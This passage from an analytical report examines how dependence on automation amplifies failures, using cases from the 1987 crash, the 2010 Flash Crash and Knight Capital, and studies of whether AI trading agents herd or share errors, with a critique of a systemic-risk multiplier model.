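| Failure | Main form of reliance | Did dependence on automation make it worse? |
|---|---|---|
| North America, 2003 | Operators on alarms | Very probably |
| Air France 447, 2009 | Pilots on the autopilot and stall protection | Probably, along with poor warnings |
| AWS, October 2025 | Services on a shared database and its automation | Yes through technical links, but with little sign of human complacency |
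| San Francisco, December 2025 | Cars on human confirmation | No clear sign, as the cars depended on people |
| Amazon's AI-assisted changes, reported in 2026 | Engineers on AI tools, to an unknown degree | Unproven |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018–19 | Boeing on one sensor and a quick response from pilots | Not through complacency |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | The grid on voltage control and automatic protection | No evidence of human dependence |

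The 2003 blackout and Flight 447 best support the claim that people who depend on automation handle its failures badly, though both involved older automation. The AWS and Iberian failures are better evidence that automated parts can interact dangerously, a problem that operator training alone would not remove.

### Failures get investigated and quiet saves do not

These cases can't show how often dependence makes failures worse, because people chose them for study after something had gone badly wrong. Suppose 100 control rooms lose their alarms. In 80 of them, operators rely on the alarms alone, and in 20 they also check the screens regularly. If 5% of each group has a blackout, there will be four in the first group and one in the second. Investigators will find heavy reliance on alarms in 80% of the blackouts, even though it made no difference to the risk. To discover this, they would also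 have to study the 95 control rooms that avoided a blackout.

Some of this missing evidence exists for Flight 447. Between May 2008 and March 2009, Air France crews filed nine safety reports about unreliable airspeed readings during cruise in the airline's A330s and A340s. After the crash, the airline searched its recorded flight data and found six more incidents for which crews had not filed safety reports. These 15 known incidents ended safely, which shows that a lack of high-altitude practice did not usually lead to disaster.

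The successful recoveries were also misleading, because a safe landing can show skill, hide a weakness, or do both. Investigators of earlier airspeed failures, including some at other airlines, found that crews had often dismissed the stall warning and had not applied the emergency procedure. Air France concluded in autumn 2008 that its own incidents posed no immediate threat to flight safety, partly because they had ended safely. The Lion Air crew who landed safely left important details out of their maintenance log, so the next crew did not learn how serious the fault had been.

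Automation's own successes are even easier to miss. AWS's address software presumably redirected traffic around failed machines many times before it emptied its own record, and nobody writes a public report when that works. Investigations also concentrate on the largest failures, so a collection of them makes automated systems look prone to large failures whether or not they are. A fairer test would start with every alarm failure, autopilot disconnection or faulty software change, including the harmless ones, and compare outcomes between people who relied heavily on the automation and people who did not.

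## Did automated trading calm or amplify market shocks?

Exchanges record every trade, so researchers can study the shocks that markets absorbed as well as the crashes. The automated traders in this evidence are programs that follow fixed rules, some reacting within milliseconds, rather than today's AI agents.

Automated trading calms a shock if it adds buyers when others rush to sell, and amplifies the shock if it adds to the selling or withdraws its offers to buy. Liquidity is how easily people can trade without moving the price much, and price impact is how far a trade moves it. Market makers supply liquidity and earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices.

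### Portfolio insurance in October 1987

On 19 October 1987 the S&P 500, an index of large US companies' shares, fell about 20%. *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash* (Carlson, 2007) describes portfolio insurance, a strategy that many people blamed for the crash. The strategy was supposed to limit investors' losses. It used computer models to calculate what proportion of a fund to keep in shares, a proportion that shrank as prices fell. Investors using it therefore sold as the market fell, usually through index futures, which were cheaper to trade than the shares themselves.

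Selling shares as prices fall can work for one fund, because its sales barely move the market. But a member of the task force that investigated the crash recalls, in stories.finance's *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, that funds were managing $60–90 billion of shares this way. At that scale, falling prices trigger sales that lower prices further.

Suppose insurers cover V billion dollars of shares and sell a fraction s of them for each 1% fall in price, and each billion dollars of sales lowers the price by i percent. A 1% fall then causes a further fall of g = V × s × i percent, which triggers more sales. If g is below 1, an initial fall of d grows to

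d(1 + g + g² + …) = d / (1 − g)

Each insurer follows the same rule in the following three cases. If V is 75, with invented values of 0.02 for s and 0.3 for i, g is 0.45 and a 5% fall becomes 9%. With a tenth as much insurance, the same fall becomes 5.2%. If V is still 75 but market makers run short of money and the price impact doubles, g rises to 0.9 and the 5% fall becomes 50%, unless other buyers step in.

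A week before the 1987 crash, the *Wall Street Journal* reported concerns that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout. By Friday 16 October the S&P 500 had lost over 9% in a week, and the insurers had not yet sold as much as their models required. Some institutions guessed that more sales were coming and sold first.

On Monday morning the futures market opened on time with heavy selling, but many of the New York Stock Exchange's market makers could not open trading in their stocks. As stocks opened lower, the portfolio insurers' models prompted more sales. Many of the ten largest sellers in the futures market were portfolio insurers, and together the ten accounted for half the volume, excluding market makers' trades.

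The feedback loop probably deepened the 1987 crash, but nobody can say by how much. News about taxes on takeovers and the US trade deficit had started the decline, and interest rates were rising. Trade reports ran more than an hour late, so investors didn't know what they had bought or sold, and a rumour that the exchange might close prompted more selling. The automation was slow by later standards, because portfolio insurers ran their models only periodically and traded in batches.

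Another kind of program, index arbitrage, bought whichever was cheaper, the futures or the shares, and sold the other. This spread selling from the futures market to the stock market, but it also gave the futures market buyers. On Tuesday the exchange barred index arbitrage traders from its automated order system, and futures and share prices diverged.

### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

US share prices fell 5–6% within minutes on the afternoon of 6 May 2010 and recovered almost as quickly. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate US futures and shares. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 then worth a little over $50,000.

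1. At 14:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in its shares. Its program aimed for 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. The market was already nervous about Greek debt, and buy orders for the E-mini had shrunk by 55% since the morning.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very rapidly and hold little for long, were among the first buyers. They accumulated about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 14:41 and 14:44. The price fell about 3% in those four minutes.
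3. From 14:45:13 to 14:45:27 these fast traders passed contracts rapidly back and forth. They traded more than 27,000 but added only about 200 to their holdings, and the price fell another 1.7%.
4. By 14:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the number that morning. The exchange's software halted trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

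The selling program contained an amplifying loop, because it sold faster when trading was heavy, even if buyers were just reselling its contracts. Suppose other trading amounts to 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells is resold m times. If the program sells S contracts in one minute, it sells 0.09 × [10,000 + (1 + m)S] in the next. With no reselling, its sales settle at about 990 a minute. If each contract is resold five times, they settle at about 1,960, and above roughly ten resales they grow without limit. The actual program sold all 75,000 contracts in 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts.

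The five-second pause stopped trades but let people and programs enter or cancel orders, and trading restarted with an auction. The timing of the pause suggests it ended the fall, though after a drop of more than 5% some buyers might have arrived anyway. The program kept selling until about 14:51. It had sold about 35,000 of its roughly 75,000 contracts before the pause, so it must have sold about 40,000 afterwards, while prices were rising rapidly. The market could absorb these sales once buyers had returned.

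Individual stocks had a separate crisis. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell, so that staff could check for bad data or excessive risk. Some firms then withdrew from the market altogether. Others tried trading by hand but had to focus on a few stocks because they could not keep up with nearly ten times the usual volume. Bainbridge had expected this kind of difficulty when people take over from a machine, although here the volume alone might have been too much even for well-practised traders.

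With so few buyers left, some orders were filled at placeholder prices that market makers had never expected anyone to use. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, including some at a penny and others at $100,000. Each firm had a good reason to pause, but because many paused at once, there was almost nobody to trade with. The exchange's pause avoided this problem because it also prevented anyone from selling while buyers were absent.

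### The dispute over the cause

Regulators' staff concluded that the large sale had set off the crash by interacting with other trading programs. The report did not name the seller, but many people blamed the fund manager Waddell & Reed, which said it had not meant to disrupt the markets. Duffy, of the exchange operator CME, told Congress that its markets had functioned properly, though CME had an obvious interest in saying so. Duffy (2010) put the day's trading at 5.7 million E-minis, so the sale was only about 1.3% of the volume.

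That percentage understates the sale's importance, because volume counts the same contract every time it changes hands. Between 14:32 and 14:45, investors reducing their holdings sold about 80,000 contracts net, and those adding to theirs bought about 50,000. The program sold 35,000 contracts, more than the 30,000 gap between the two groups. Without those sales, the two sides might have roughly matched, although some buyers may have bought only because the price had fallen.

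In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017) examined how the fast traders behaved. Using records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May and the accounts involved, they identified the 16 most active accounts that traded constantly while holding little. These made up about 34% of volume on the first three days. They then measured, second by second, how the accounts' holdings changed as prices moved.

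The fast traders' pattern did not change significantly during the fall, although the slower market makers' did. So the fast traders probably didn't panic or switch to a new strategy. They bought a few thousand contracts and then sold them, as they did every day. Together, the fast traders and market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts, which wasn't nearly enough to absorb a sale of 75,000.

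Fast traders' ordinary behaviour could still make things worse. On normal days, they made about 34% of the trades that accepted an existing offer to sell. Just before the price rose, their share was 58%, so they were often taking the last contracts at the lower price before slower traders could. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that fast traders had not caused the crash but had contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of everyone else. The published version has milder wording.

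The regulators drew partly on an early version of this research, so the academic and official accounts are not fully independent. Kirilenko and colleagues list rival explanations. Easley and colleagues found signs of unusually one-sided trading hours before the crash, and Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down. The data company Nanex argued that the large seller had only posted offers and waited for buyers, but Menkveld and Yueshen found that half the seller's orders were for immediate sale. US prosecutors later charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large E-mini orders that he intended to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but his plea doesn't establish how much his orders contributed to the fall.

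Most of these explanations are compatible. Buyers were already scarce when a program that did not take price into account made an unusually large sale, and the traders who normally smooth out such sales could hold only a small part of it.

### Knight Capital's faulty software

A faulty program can trade on a similar scale without causing a market-wide crash. On 1 August 2012 the market maker Knight Capital began using new software, which a technician had failed to install on one of its eight servers. Old code on that server kept sending orders after customers' requests had been filled. Staff then removed the new software from the other seven servers, which activated the old code there too. In about 45 minutes Knight made over four million trades in 154 stocks and lost more than $460 million.

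Some of those stocks moved sharply, but the broad market did not. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others, so its errors did little to push the overall market up or down. The 2010 sale was smaller than Knight's unwanted positions combined, but all of it pushed prices down, in a contract linked to hundreds of stocks. Other firms were also still willing to trade, and many presumably profited from Knight's mistakes. The loss fell mostly on Knight, which was nearly destroyed and needed a rescue from investors within days.

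### Cheaper trading on ordinary days

Spreads shrank in the early 2000s as automated trading grew, but that doesn't show that one caused the other. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2011), in *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity*, found a good way to test whether it did. Clerks at the New York Stock Exchange used to type in the best available prices. In 2003 the exchange introduced software that published them automatically, starting with six stocks in January and reaching the last in May. The software gave trading programs faster information, and because it was phased in, the researchers could compare stocks that had it with stocks that didn't yet.

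Automated trading narrowed spreads for large companies' stocks. In a 2008 working paper, Hendershott and colleagues report that electronic messages, their measure of automated activity, rose by about half among the most active stocks. For the largest companies, the cost of trading relative to the midpoint between the buying and selling prices fell by 0.17 hundredths of a percent. Someone buying 1,000 shares at the average price of $45.90 would have saved about 78 cents, a tiny amount for one trade that adds up over an entire market. The number of shares on offer at the best price shrank slightly, but too little to cancel the benefit. Small companies' stocks showed no clear effect, perhaps because most of them got the software at the very end, which left little to compare.

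Liquidity suppliers' profits rose, although Hendershott and colleagues had expected competition between programs to reduce them. Trading became cheaper because these suppliers lost less to better-informed traders. The researchers suspect that programs can cancel an out-of-date offer before someone takes advantage of it. Fast cancellation lets programs offer better prices on an ordinary day, but it also lets them withdraw their offers in a crash, leaving little liquidity.

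The study is strong evidence that automation improved everyday trading, but it covers eight months in which share prices generally rose. It also groups all automated trading together, including programs that split a large order into small pieces, like the one that sold 75,000 E-minis in 2010. The same technology can therefore reduce costs in one market and overwhelm another, depending on its settings and on who is buying.

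### Sharp moves in one stock and in many

*High frequency trading and extreme price movements* (Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues, 2018) examined what fast traders do during sudden price changes of all kinds, not just famous crashes. According to a draft of the study, the researchers divided Nasdaq trading in 40 large stocks during 2008 and 2009 into ten-second intervals and selected the most extreme 0.1% of price moves. This gave them 45,200 cases, with an average move of about half a percent.

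They then compared how much fast traders bought or sold in the direction of each move with how much they traded against it. The draft gives these averages per stock:

| Extreme moves | Share of cases | Fast traders' net trading |
|---|---|---|
| In one stock alone | 43% | 1,296 shares against the move |
| In two or more stocks at once | 57% | 549 shares with the move |
| All | 100% | 243 shares against the move |

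The overall average combines two opposite results. Fast traders calmed moves in single stocks, were about neutral when two stocks moved at once, and added to the pressure by joining the move when three or more did. They traded against the largest quarter of moves more than against the smallest, so the size of a move did not have the same effect.

Brogaard and colleagues found little evidence that fast traders caused extreme price moves. Even when many stocks moved together, fast traders added less pressure on prices than their usual behaviour would predict for moves of that size. But the data covered only Nasdaq, which handled 30–40% of trading in these stocks. Fast traders might have been supplying liquidity there while taking it elsewhere, although the researchers thought this unlikely.

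Desagre, Laly and colleagues (2019) reached a different conclusion for even shorter events. In 74 Nasdaq stocks between 2008 and 2010, they found that fast traders significantly worsened extreme moves lasting 1.5 seconds, and that slower traders helped prices recover. Both findings could be correct if fast traders took liquidity in the first second and supplied it over the next nine, but Brogaard and colleagues checked individual seconds in their draft and found no sign of such a switch in the average case. The difference may therefore partly come from how each team chose its events. Trading rules and programs have changed since 2010, so these effects may be larger or smaller now.

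### Why a market-wide shock is different

Fast traders limit how much they can lose, which may explain why they steady prices when one stock falls but not when many fall together. Suppose a firm buys a falling stock and the value of its holding typically swings by $1,000. If it holds n such stocks and they move independently, many of the swings cancel out and the total is about $1,000 × √n. With a limit of $5,000, the firm can hold 25 stocks. In a market-wide fall, they move together and the total is $1,000 × n, so the firm can hold only five and would have to drop the other 20 when sellers most need buyers.

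Brogaard and colleagues' draft supports this explanation. In its estimates, fast traders could lose more than five times as much over the next ten seconds when more than ten stocks moved at once as when only one did. As more stocks moved together, fast traders also cut back their offers to trade more sharply than their demands for immediate trades.

The evidence of calm markets is therefore compatible with the evidence of crashes. Hendershott and colleagues measured the cost of ordinary trading, when buyers and sellers roughly balance and a program needs to hold shares only briefly. In the single-stock cases, fast traders could spread their risk across many companies. In 2010 the selling affected the whole market, and they hit their limits all at once. Fast traders did dampen shocks, but their capacity to do so was fixed, like that of the remote workers who answered Waymo's requests during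 the San Francisco power cut.

A small group can supply much of that capacity, as with the 16 accounts that handled a third of E-mini trading. The Congressional Research Service's *High-Frequency Trading* describes a concern that a shock to a few active firms could harm the entire market. More fast traders would not necessarily solve the problem if they all had similar limits on losses, because they would tend to stop buying at the same time.

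Other traders filled most of the gap between sellers and buyers in the Flash Crash by buying futures, and they probably sold shares at the same time. Kirilenko and colleagues suggest that doing both let them hold more futures than the fast traders could. It also passed the selling on to the stock market, as index arbitrage had done in 1987.

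## Will AI trading agents act alike under stress?

The fast traders of 2010 followed fixed rules, and they stopped buying at the same time because they had similar limits on losses. An AI trading agent is a program that pursues a goal with little human direction. It can read a news story, estimate what a share is worth and decide whether to sell. Thousands of agents might disagree, as human investors do, so that someone is always willing to buy. But they might all reach the same conclusion within seconds, because many of them run on the same few language models.

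AI trading agents could herd by copying one another's trades, or separately make the same mistake because they share a model, training data or a news feed. Most of the reassuring evidence so far is about copying, and most of the worrying evidence is about shared mistakes.

### How much authority firms give to AI

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole British financial system. According to its *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee saw little evidence that firms had adopted advanced AI in a way that presented systemic risk. Few seemed to be using it for core trading and investment or to decide who gets credit, partly because firms found such systems too unpredictable and hard to interpret. The committee expected the risks to grow, perhaps quickly. It also noted that a firm choosing whether to use an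 agent may not consider the harm to everyone else if markets become more prone to sharp moves.

In her June 2026 speech *Agents of change*, Bank of England deputy governor Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research. By November the Bank was more worried about the agents. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) cites recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, both individually and when they interact, and notes that common technologies and providers have deepened the links between firms. According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the committee still considered the use of agents in systemically important functions limited.

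Business Quarter also reports on a survey of financial firms, which the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in October. Of the firms that answered the full survey, 80% used agents to support decisions that people still controlled, 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had systems with conditional autonomy and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The survey covered financial services in general, so it doesn't show how many of these agents place trades.

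The Brussels Times reports Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), as saying that 5% of asset managers in a 2026 survey gave AI autonomous or semi-autonomous authority over investment recommendations or trades. The share that let AI place trades may be smaller, since the figure includes recommendations. But the 5% is a share of firms, not of money, and a few large firms can matter a great deal, as the 16 accounts that handled a third of trading in E-mini futures did in 2010.

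Small investors may be moving faster. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a report by the US brokerage Robinhood of more than 150,000 agentic trading accounts by September 2026, though this count doesn't show how much money the agents control. Professional traders quoted in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) think the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships will keep them in work for a while. They have an interest in thinking so, but their view fits the surveys.

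With so little use in professional markets, researchers have no crash involving these agents to study. They have to rely on experiments and simulations.

### Language models that ignore the crowd

Copying other investors can be sensible. Suppose each investor gets a private tip about whether a share will rise or fall, and each tip is right 70% of the time. The first two investors get tips that it will rise, so they buy. The third gets a tip that it will fall. If the price has not yet moved, the two purchases outweigh the third tip, and the share still has a 70% chance of rising, so the third investor should buy too. So should everyone after that, whatever their own tips. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two tips are both wrong 9% of the time, and then everyone buys a bad share even though most of the later tips are correct.

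In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), US Federal Reserve economists Hansen and Lee tested whether language models behave this way. They repeated an experiment that Cipriani and Guarino had run with 32 financial professionals. Participants traded an asset without knowing its true value. Each received a private signal, a colour that showed whether a high or a low value was more likely, and could also consider earlier trading. Hansen and Lee gave four language models instructions that closely followed the original ones, and averaged the results.

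The models acted on their private signals in 61–97% of decisions, depending on the version of the experiment, compared with 46–51% for the professionals. Cascades, in which a participant disregards their own signal and responds to other people's trades, made up 0–9% of the models' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. A participant in a cascade can trade with the crowd or against it, and the models traded against the trend when they entered one. In Aldridge's market model, the AI models would be contrarians, who shorten runs of falling prices.

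This independence sometimes cost the models money, because other people's trades contain useful information. Hansen and Lee therefore ran another version in which they explained to the models how to make the most profitable decision. The models then entered cascades when doing so was profitable, although they still tended to avoid following the herd. Hansen and Lee think financial firms would probably fine-tune their agents along these lines, so the agents firms use may imitate more than those in the main experiment.

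The results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro, which newer models have long since surpassed. The task was also far simpler than trading in a crisis, because the agents had no borrowed money, no lender demanding repayment and no contradictory news to interpret.

A more basic limit is that the experiment gave agents their own private signals, so it could show whether they copied one another but not whether they would misread the same news in the same way. Hansen and Lee say their study does not cover the risk of shared models. The models' tendency to follow their own information makes them look safe when that information differs, but if many agents read the same false report, it could make them more dangerous because they would trade together. At the rates in the experiment, 61–97% of the models would act on the report, compared with about half of the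 professionals.

One variation came close to producing such an error. When Hansen and Lee used green for high value and red for low, the models behaved much as before. When they swapped the colours, the models made very few rational decisions, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. The models had presumably learned from human writing to treat red as bad. On a stock exchange, many agents would make the same mistake at once without copying one another.

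### A run on a simulated fund

Fear of being the last to withdraw is the strongest reason to act like everyone else. *Ex Machina*, an ECB working paper by Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, simulates a mutual fund whose investors can withdraw early or wait for its investment to mature. Waiting becomes less attractive as more investors withdraw, especially if the fund's assets are hard to sell. Everyone should withdraw if the fund is very weak and wait if it is very strong. In between, each investor does best to do what the others do, so either outcome can sustain itself.

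The researchers replaced the human investors with two kinds of AI. One was Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that firms already use in algorithmic trading. The program keeps a score for each action, adjusts it after each result and mostly picks the action with the higher score. The other was a language model that reasoned through the decision in words.

| Situation | Q-learning programs | Language models |
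|---|---|---|
| Very weak or very strong fund | All leave or all stay, as they should | The same |
| Fund in between | All switch from staying to leaving at one threshold | Disagree, so only some leave |
| Added risk that the investment defaults | Leave together too often, even when the fund is strong | Largely unaffected |
| Investors see only noisy private signals of the fund's strength | Some keep leaving needlessly | Mostly leave or stay as theory predicts, around one threshold |

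The Q-learning programs overreacted to default because of what psychologists call the hot stove effect, after a cat that burns itself once and then avoids cold stoves too. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a shorter account of the research, explains that each default lowers the value the program assigns to staying. Suppose staying earns 10 nine times out of ten and loses 40 the tenth time, for an average of 5, while leaving always earns 3. A program that has correctly scored staying at 5 moves its score a tenth of the way towards each new result. One default lowers the score to 0.5, below the 3 it gets for leaving, so the program leaves. Three good results in a row would bring the score back above 3, but the program can only get them if it sometimes tries staying again. A language model that works out the average stays, because 5 is more than 3.

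The numbers are invented, but the example shows how a large group of programs could come to behave alike without communicating. Every program that stayed in the fund loses money in a default, so all of them learn to avoid the fund at the same time. An experience that would make a single investor too cautious may set off a run when many programs share it.

Even with identical instructions, the language models made different predictions about what the other investors would do. This is reassuring because it means that investors who share a model won't necessarily make the same decision, at least when the right choice depends on guessing what others will choose. But the disagreement also makes it hard to predict how many investors will leave, so a fund manager could struggle to decide how much cash to hold.

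The disagreement largely disappeared when the language models received slightly different private signals about the fund instead of seeing its true condition. Real investors usually have imperfect information like this, so the reassuring disagreement came from the less realistic version of the simulation. The private signals led the models to form similar expectations about one another, and they switched from staying to leaving near the threshold that economic theory predicts. A small piece of bad news could then push many of them past it together. The simulation compared the models with theory rather than with people, so it doesn't show whether they would leave sooner than people would.

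### Errors that models share

Wang and Saxena summarise several studies that directly measured how often language models make the same mistakes. Errors are correlated across models, and the stock-price predictions of eight language models tend to rise and fall together. In a simulated market, trading agents acted more alike when they shared a prompt. In a prediction market, where forecasters bet on future events, ten AI forecasters were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones.

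To see how strong that correlation is, suppose that n forecasters make errors of the same typical size and every pair has correlation c. Averaging their forecasts is then as good as averaging

n / [1 + (n − 1)c]

independent forecasts. For ten forecasters to be worth 1.4, c must be about 0.68. Adding more hardly helps, because the total can never exceed 1/c, which is about 1.5. A thousand such forecasters would therefore be worth barely more than ten.

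If the ten devices' errors in the earlier worked example had a correlation of 0.68, they would typically push the system about 1.3 units off course, close to the 1.5 units for identical errors. A market whose investors use ten different AI products may look diverse to a regulator but still behave almost as if every investor used the same one.

Newer models may not be more diverse. Wang and Saxena describe a simulation by Ross and colleagues in which language-model traders read the same misleading commentary and mispriced an asset together. The more capable models acted more alike. Better models should agree more often because they are more often right, and that agreement is harmless. But when the same report misleads them, fewer traders are left to take the other side and correct the price.

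People's errors are correlated too. Analysts read the same company reports, attend the same conferences and worry about straying from the consensus. A figure of 1.4 would be less alarming if ten human forecasters were equivalent to only two independent ones. To show that AI makes markets more uniform, researchers would have to put the same questions to the agents and the people those agents would replace.

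Whether similarity does harm also depends on what the agents have in common. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash modelled on the 2010 crash and added 400 agents based on a language model that sells when prices fall. The crash deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%. Hansen and Lee's models, by contrast, tended to trade against the trend. If the 400 agents had all bought as prices fell, they might have cushioned the crash, although they could also have bought too much too late and caused a new swing. The number 400 doesn't translate directly to a real market, because the effect depends on how much each agent trades and how much the other traders can absorb.

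AI agents can also trade alike because they cooperate. According to The Brussels Times, Lagarde cited research in which AI trading programs in a simulated market learned to collude without communicating. Colluding programs earn more at other traders' expense, so the danger is distorted prices on ordinary days as well as a sudden crash. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Jonathan Hall, a member of the Financial Policy Committee, has warned of collusion, greater volatility and threats to liquidity.

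The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to test whether AI agents herd, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. One project, Logos, puts AI agents in simulated markets as portfolio managers. Experiments so far have mostly studied copying and shared errors separately, but Logos could test them together.

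### A multiplier for shared signals

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, try to estimate how much shared AI signals add to losses in a severe shock. Their model combines adoption, similarity and feedback into a single number, which they call the coupling:

r = φρβ / λ′

Here φ is the share of institutions that use AI, and ρ is how similar their AI signals are, from 0 for independent signals to 1 for identical ones. β is the strength of the feedback from prices. Traders who act on a forecast push the price towards it, and the new price then serves as confirmation of the forecast in programs that learn from it. λ′ is price impact, with a small adjustment for this feedback.

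Severe losses grow by a factor of

M = 1 / (1 − r)

This has the same form as the portfolio-insurance loop in the 1987 crash. If φ, ρ or β is zero, r is zero and M is 1, so AI adds nothing to the losses. Widespread use of AI is therefore harmless in the model if the signals are independent.

Meng and Chen estimate φ at about 0.70, ρ at about 0.60 and β at about 0.28. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which makes the loss multiplier, M, between 1.18 and 1.54. A shock that would otherwise cost investors $100 billion would therefore cost them $118–154 billion.

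The effect of adoption grows faster as adoption spreads. The table uses Meng and Chen's estimates of similarity and feedback, and holds λ′ at 0.5, a value chosen to put r near the middle of their range at 70% adoption.

| Share of institutions using AI | r | Losses multiply by |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 35% | 0.12 | 1.13 |
| 70% | 0.24 | 1.31 |
| 100% | 0.34 | 1.51 |

Meng and Chen call their 18–54% increase in losses large relative to the countercyclical buffer, extra capital of 0–2.5% of risk-weighted assets that regulators can require banks to hold. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because one is a share of losses and the other a share of assets. A bank that would have lost 4% of its risk-weighted assets in a shock would lose 4.7–6.2% with the amplification. The extra loss of 0.7–2.2 percentage points is comparable to the buffer, but it would be much smaller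 for a bank facing a much smaller initial loss.

### Why skill loss makes the change hard to reverse

In the model, investment managers have a reason to use AI even when their own judgement is better. They are likely to keep their jobs if everyone else makes the same mistake, but may lose them if they are wrong alone. Each manager who switches to AI increases this pressure on the rest. Adoption can therefore rise slowly for years and then jump, which makes the multiplier jump too.

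Managers who rely on AI lose skill, which makes it harder to go back to their own research. Suppose that a manager's own research earns 10 units a year, AI earns 8, and the career risk of differing from everyone else is equivalent to losing c units a year. The manager switches to AI once c is above 2. After some years of disuse, the manager's own research would earn only 9, so the manager would return to it only if c fell below 1. A regulator who reduced c to 1.5 before the switch would have prevented it, but the same reduction now would not reverse it. If the manager's skill declined until their own research would earn only 7, they would stay with AI even with no career risk.

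Meng and Chen argue that skill loss separates their model from earlier models of traders with correlated signals. In the earlier models, investors remove the danger at once when they stop sharing signals, but in Meng and Chen's model the alternative to AI has deteriorated in the meantime. They accept that other slow changes, such as a gradual weakening of firms' finances, could create a similar trap.

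Their evidence that skill declines this way is weaker than the model requires. They cite the simulator study of 747 pilots as confirmation that skills decay with disuse, but the study could not measure decay. They also cite Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which mainly showed that analysts did worse without a useful tool. The accountants whose firm dropped its software did lose knowledge but later recovered it. If investment managers are like these accountants, a market could slowly return to human judgement, though perhaps too slowly to help in the crisis that made it necessary.

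### Problems with the estimate

The theory's main weakness is its interpretation of λ, which measures price impact. Meng and Chen define λ as inverse market depth, because a deep market can absorb large orders without much change in price. In their model, λ falls as more institutions adopt AI, because their similar orders are partly predictable and market makers have less to fear from them. By the paper's own definition, this means the market is getting deeper. Yet Meng and Chen describe it as a fall in depth, and use that as part of their case that AI makes markets more fragile.

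Dividing by price impact is also odd. Higher price impact strengthened the portfolio-insurance loop, but in Meng and Chen's formula, r rises when each trade moves the price less. There may be an economic reason for this, but a loss of market depth can't explain it.

The mix-up may not change the answer much. If the noise common to all AI signals varies as much as the asset's value, then by the paper's formula λ is about 8% lower at the estimated levels of adoption and similarity than it would be without AI. Dividing by λ then makes r about 8% larger, whereas multiplying by it would make r about 8% smaller. With λ held constant, losses still grow at an increasing rate as adoption rises, as in the table, so the basic argument about similarity and feedback still holds.

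The estimated range of 18–54% is less secure, because it depends heavily on λ′, the least clear part of the formula. Meng and Chen's central values of φ, ρ and β multiply to only 0.118, so λ′ has to lie between about 0.34 and 0.78 to give an r of 0.15–0.35. Price impact is a change in price per unit of orders, so its value also depends on the units used to count orders.

Meng and Chen also couldn't observe directly who used AI. They used data from Form 13F, on which large investment managers in the United States report many of their holdings each quarter. The data covered 99.5 million holdings from 10,957 managers between 2013 and 2024. Meng and Chen inferred the AI adoption rate from how much managers' portfolios had converged, but portfolios can converge for other reasons, such as the growth of index funds or a general rush into the same technology shares. This method also risks circular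 reasoning, since a study that identifies AI users by their similarity can't then use that similarity to show what AI does.

Meng and Chen try to isolate the effect of AI by predicting each manager's adoption from how receptive to technology the manager was beforehand and how far other managers' portfolios converged. The prediction excludes the manager's own later choices but still relies on convergence, so a trend that affected technology-minded managers more than others could produce the same result without AI.

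One of Meng and Chen's findings does bear on real institutions under stress. The spread of returns among managers that the study classes as human-led was 1.41 times as wide in periods of stress as in calm ones. For those classed as AI-led, it was 1.08 times as wide, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. Meng and Chen take this as a sign that AI-led institutions make similar errors to one another in both calm and stressed periods. The result fits their account, but managers who hold similar shares will earn similar returns in a crisis whether or not AI chose the shares. The sample also contains few crises, as they acknowledge.

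Quarterly reports miss anything that happens quickly. A fund could sell everything during a crash like the one in May 2010 and buy it back an hour later, and its next report would look as if nothing had happened. The data can show whether institutions gradually come to own the same shares, which would make them vulnerable to the same shock, but not whether trading agents would all sell in the same minute.

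Meng and Chen's estimate of feedback, β, is also indirect. They derive it from how long gaps between prices and underlying values last, but such gaps existed before AI. They accept that a proper causal estimate would need an outside event that disrupted AI predictions. Italy's month without ChatGPT was a small event of that kind.

The largest uncertainty may be how widely AI is adopted. Meng and Chen's figure is 70%, while the ECB's is 5%, at which the multiplier in the table is only 1.02. The ECB's figure covers AI with some authority of its own, whereas Meng and Chen's model also applies when a person places the order, as long as an AI signal influenced it. Most firms in the British survey already use agents to support human decisions, so the right value for φ could be well above 5%. But the survey doesn't show how many of those decisions are trades, or how often people overrule the agent.

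## Which safeguards keep dependence from amplifying failures?

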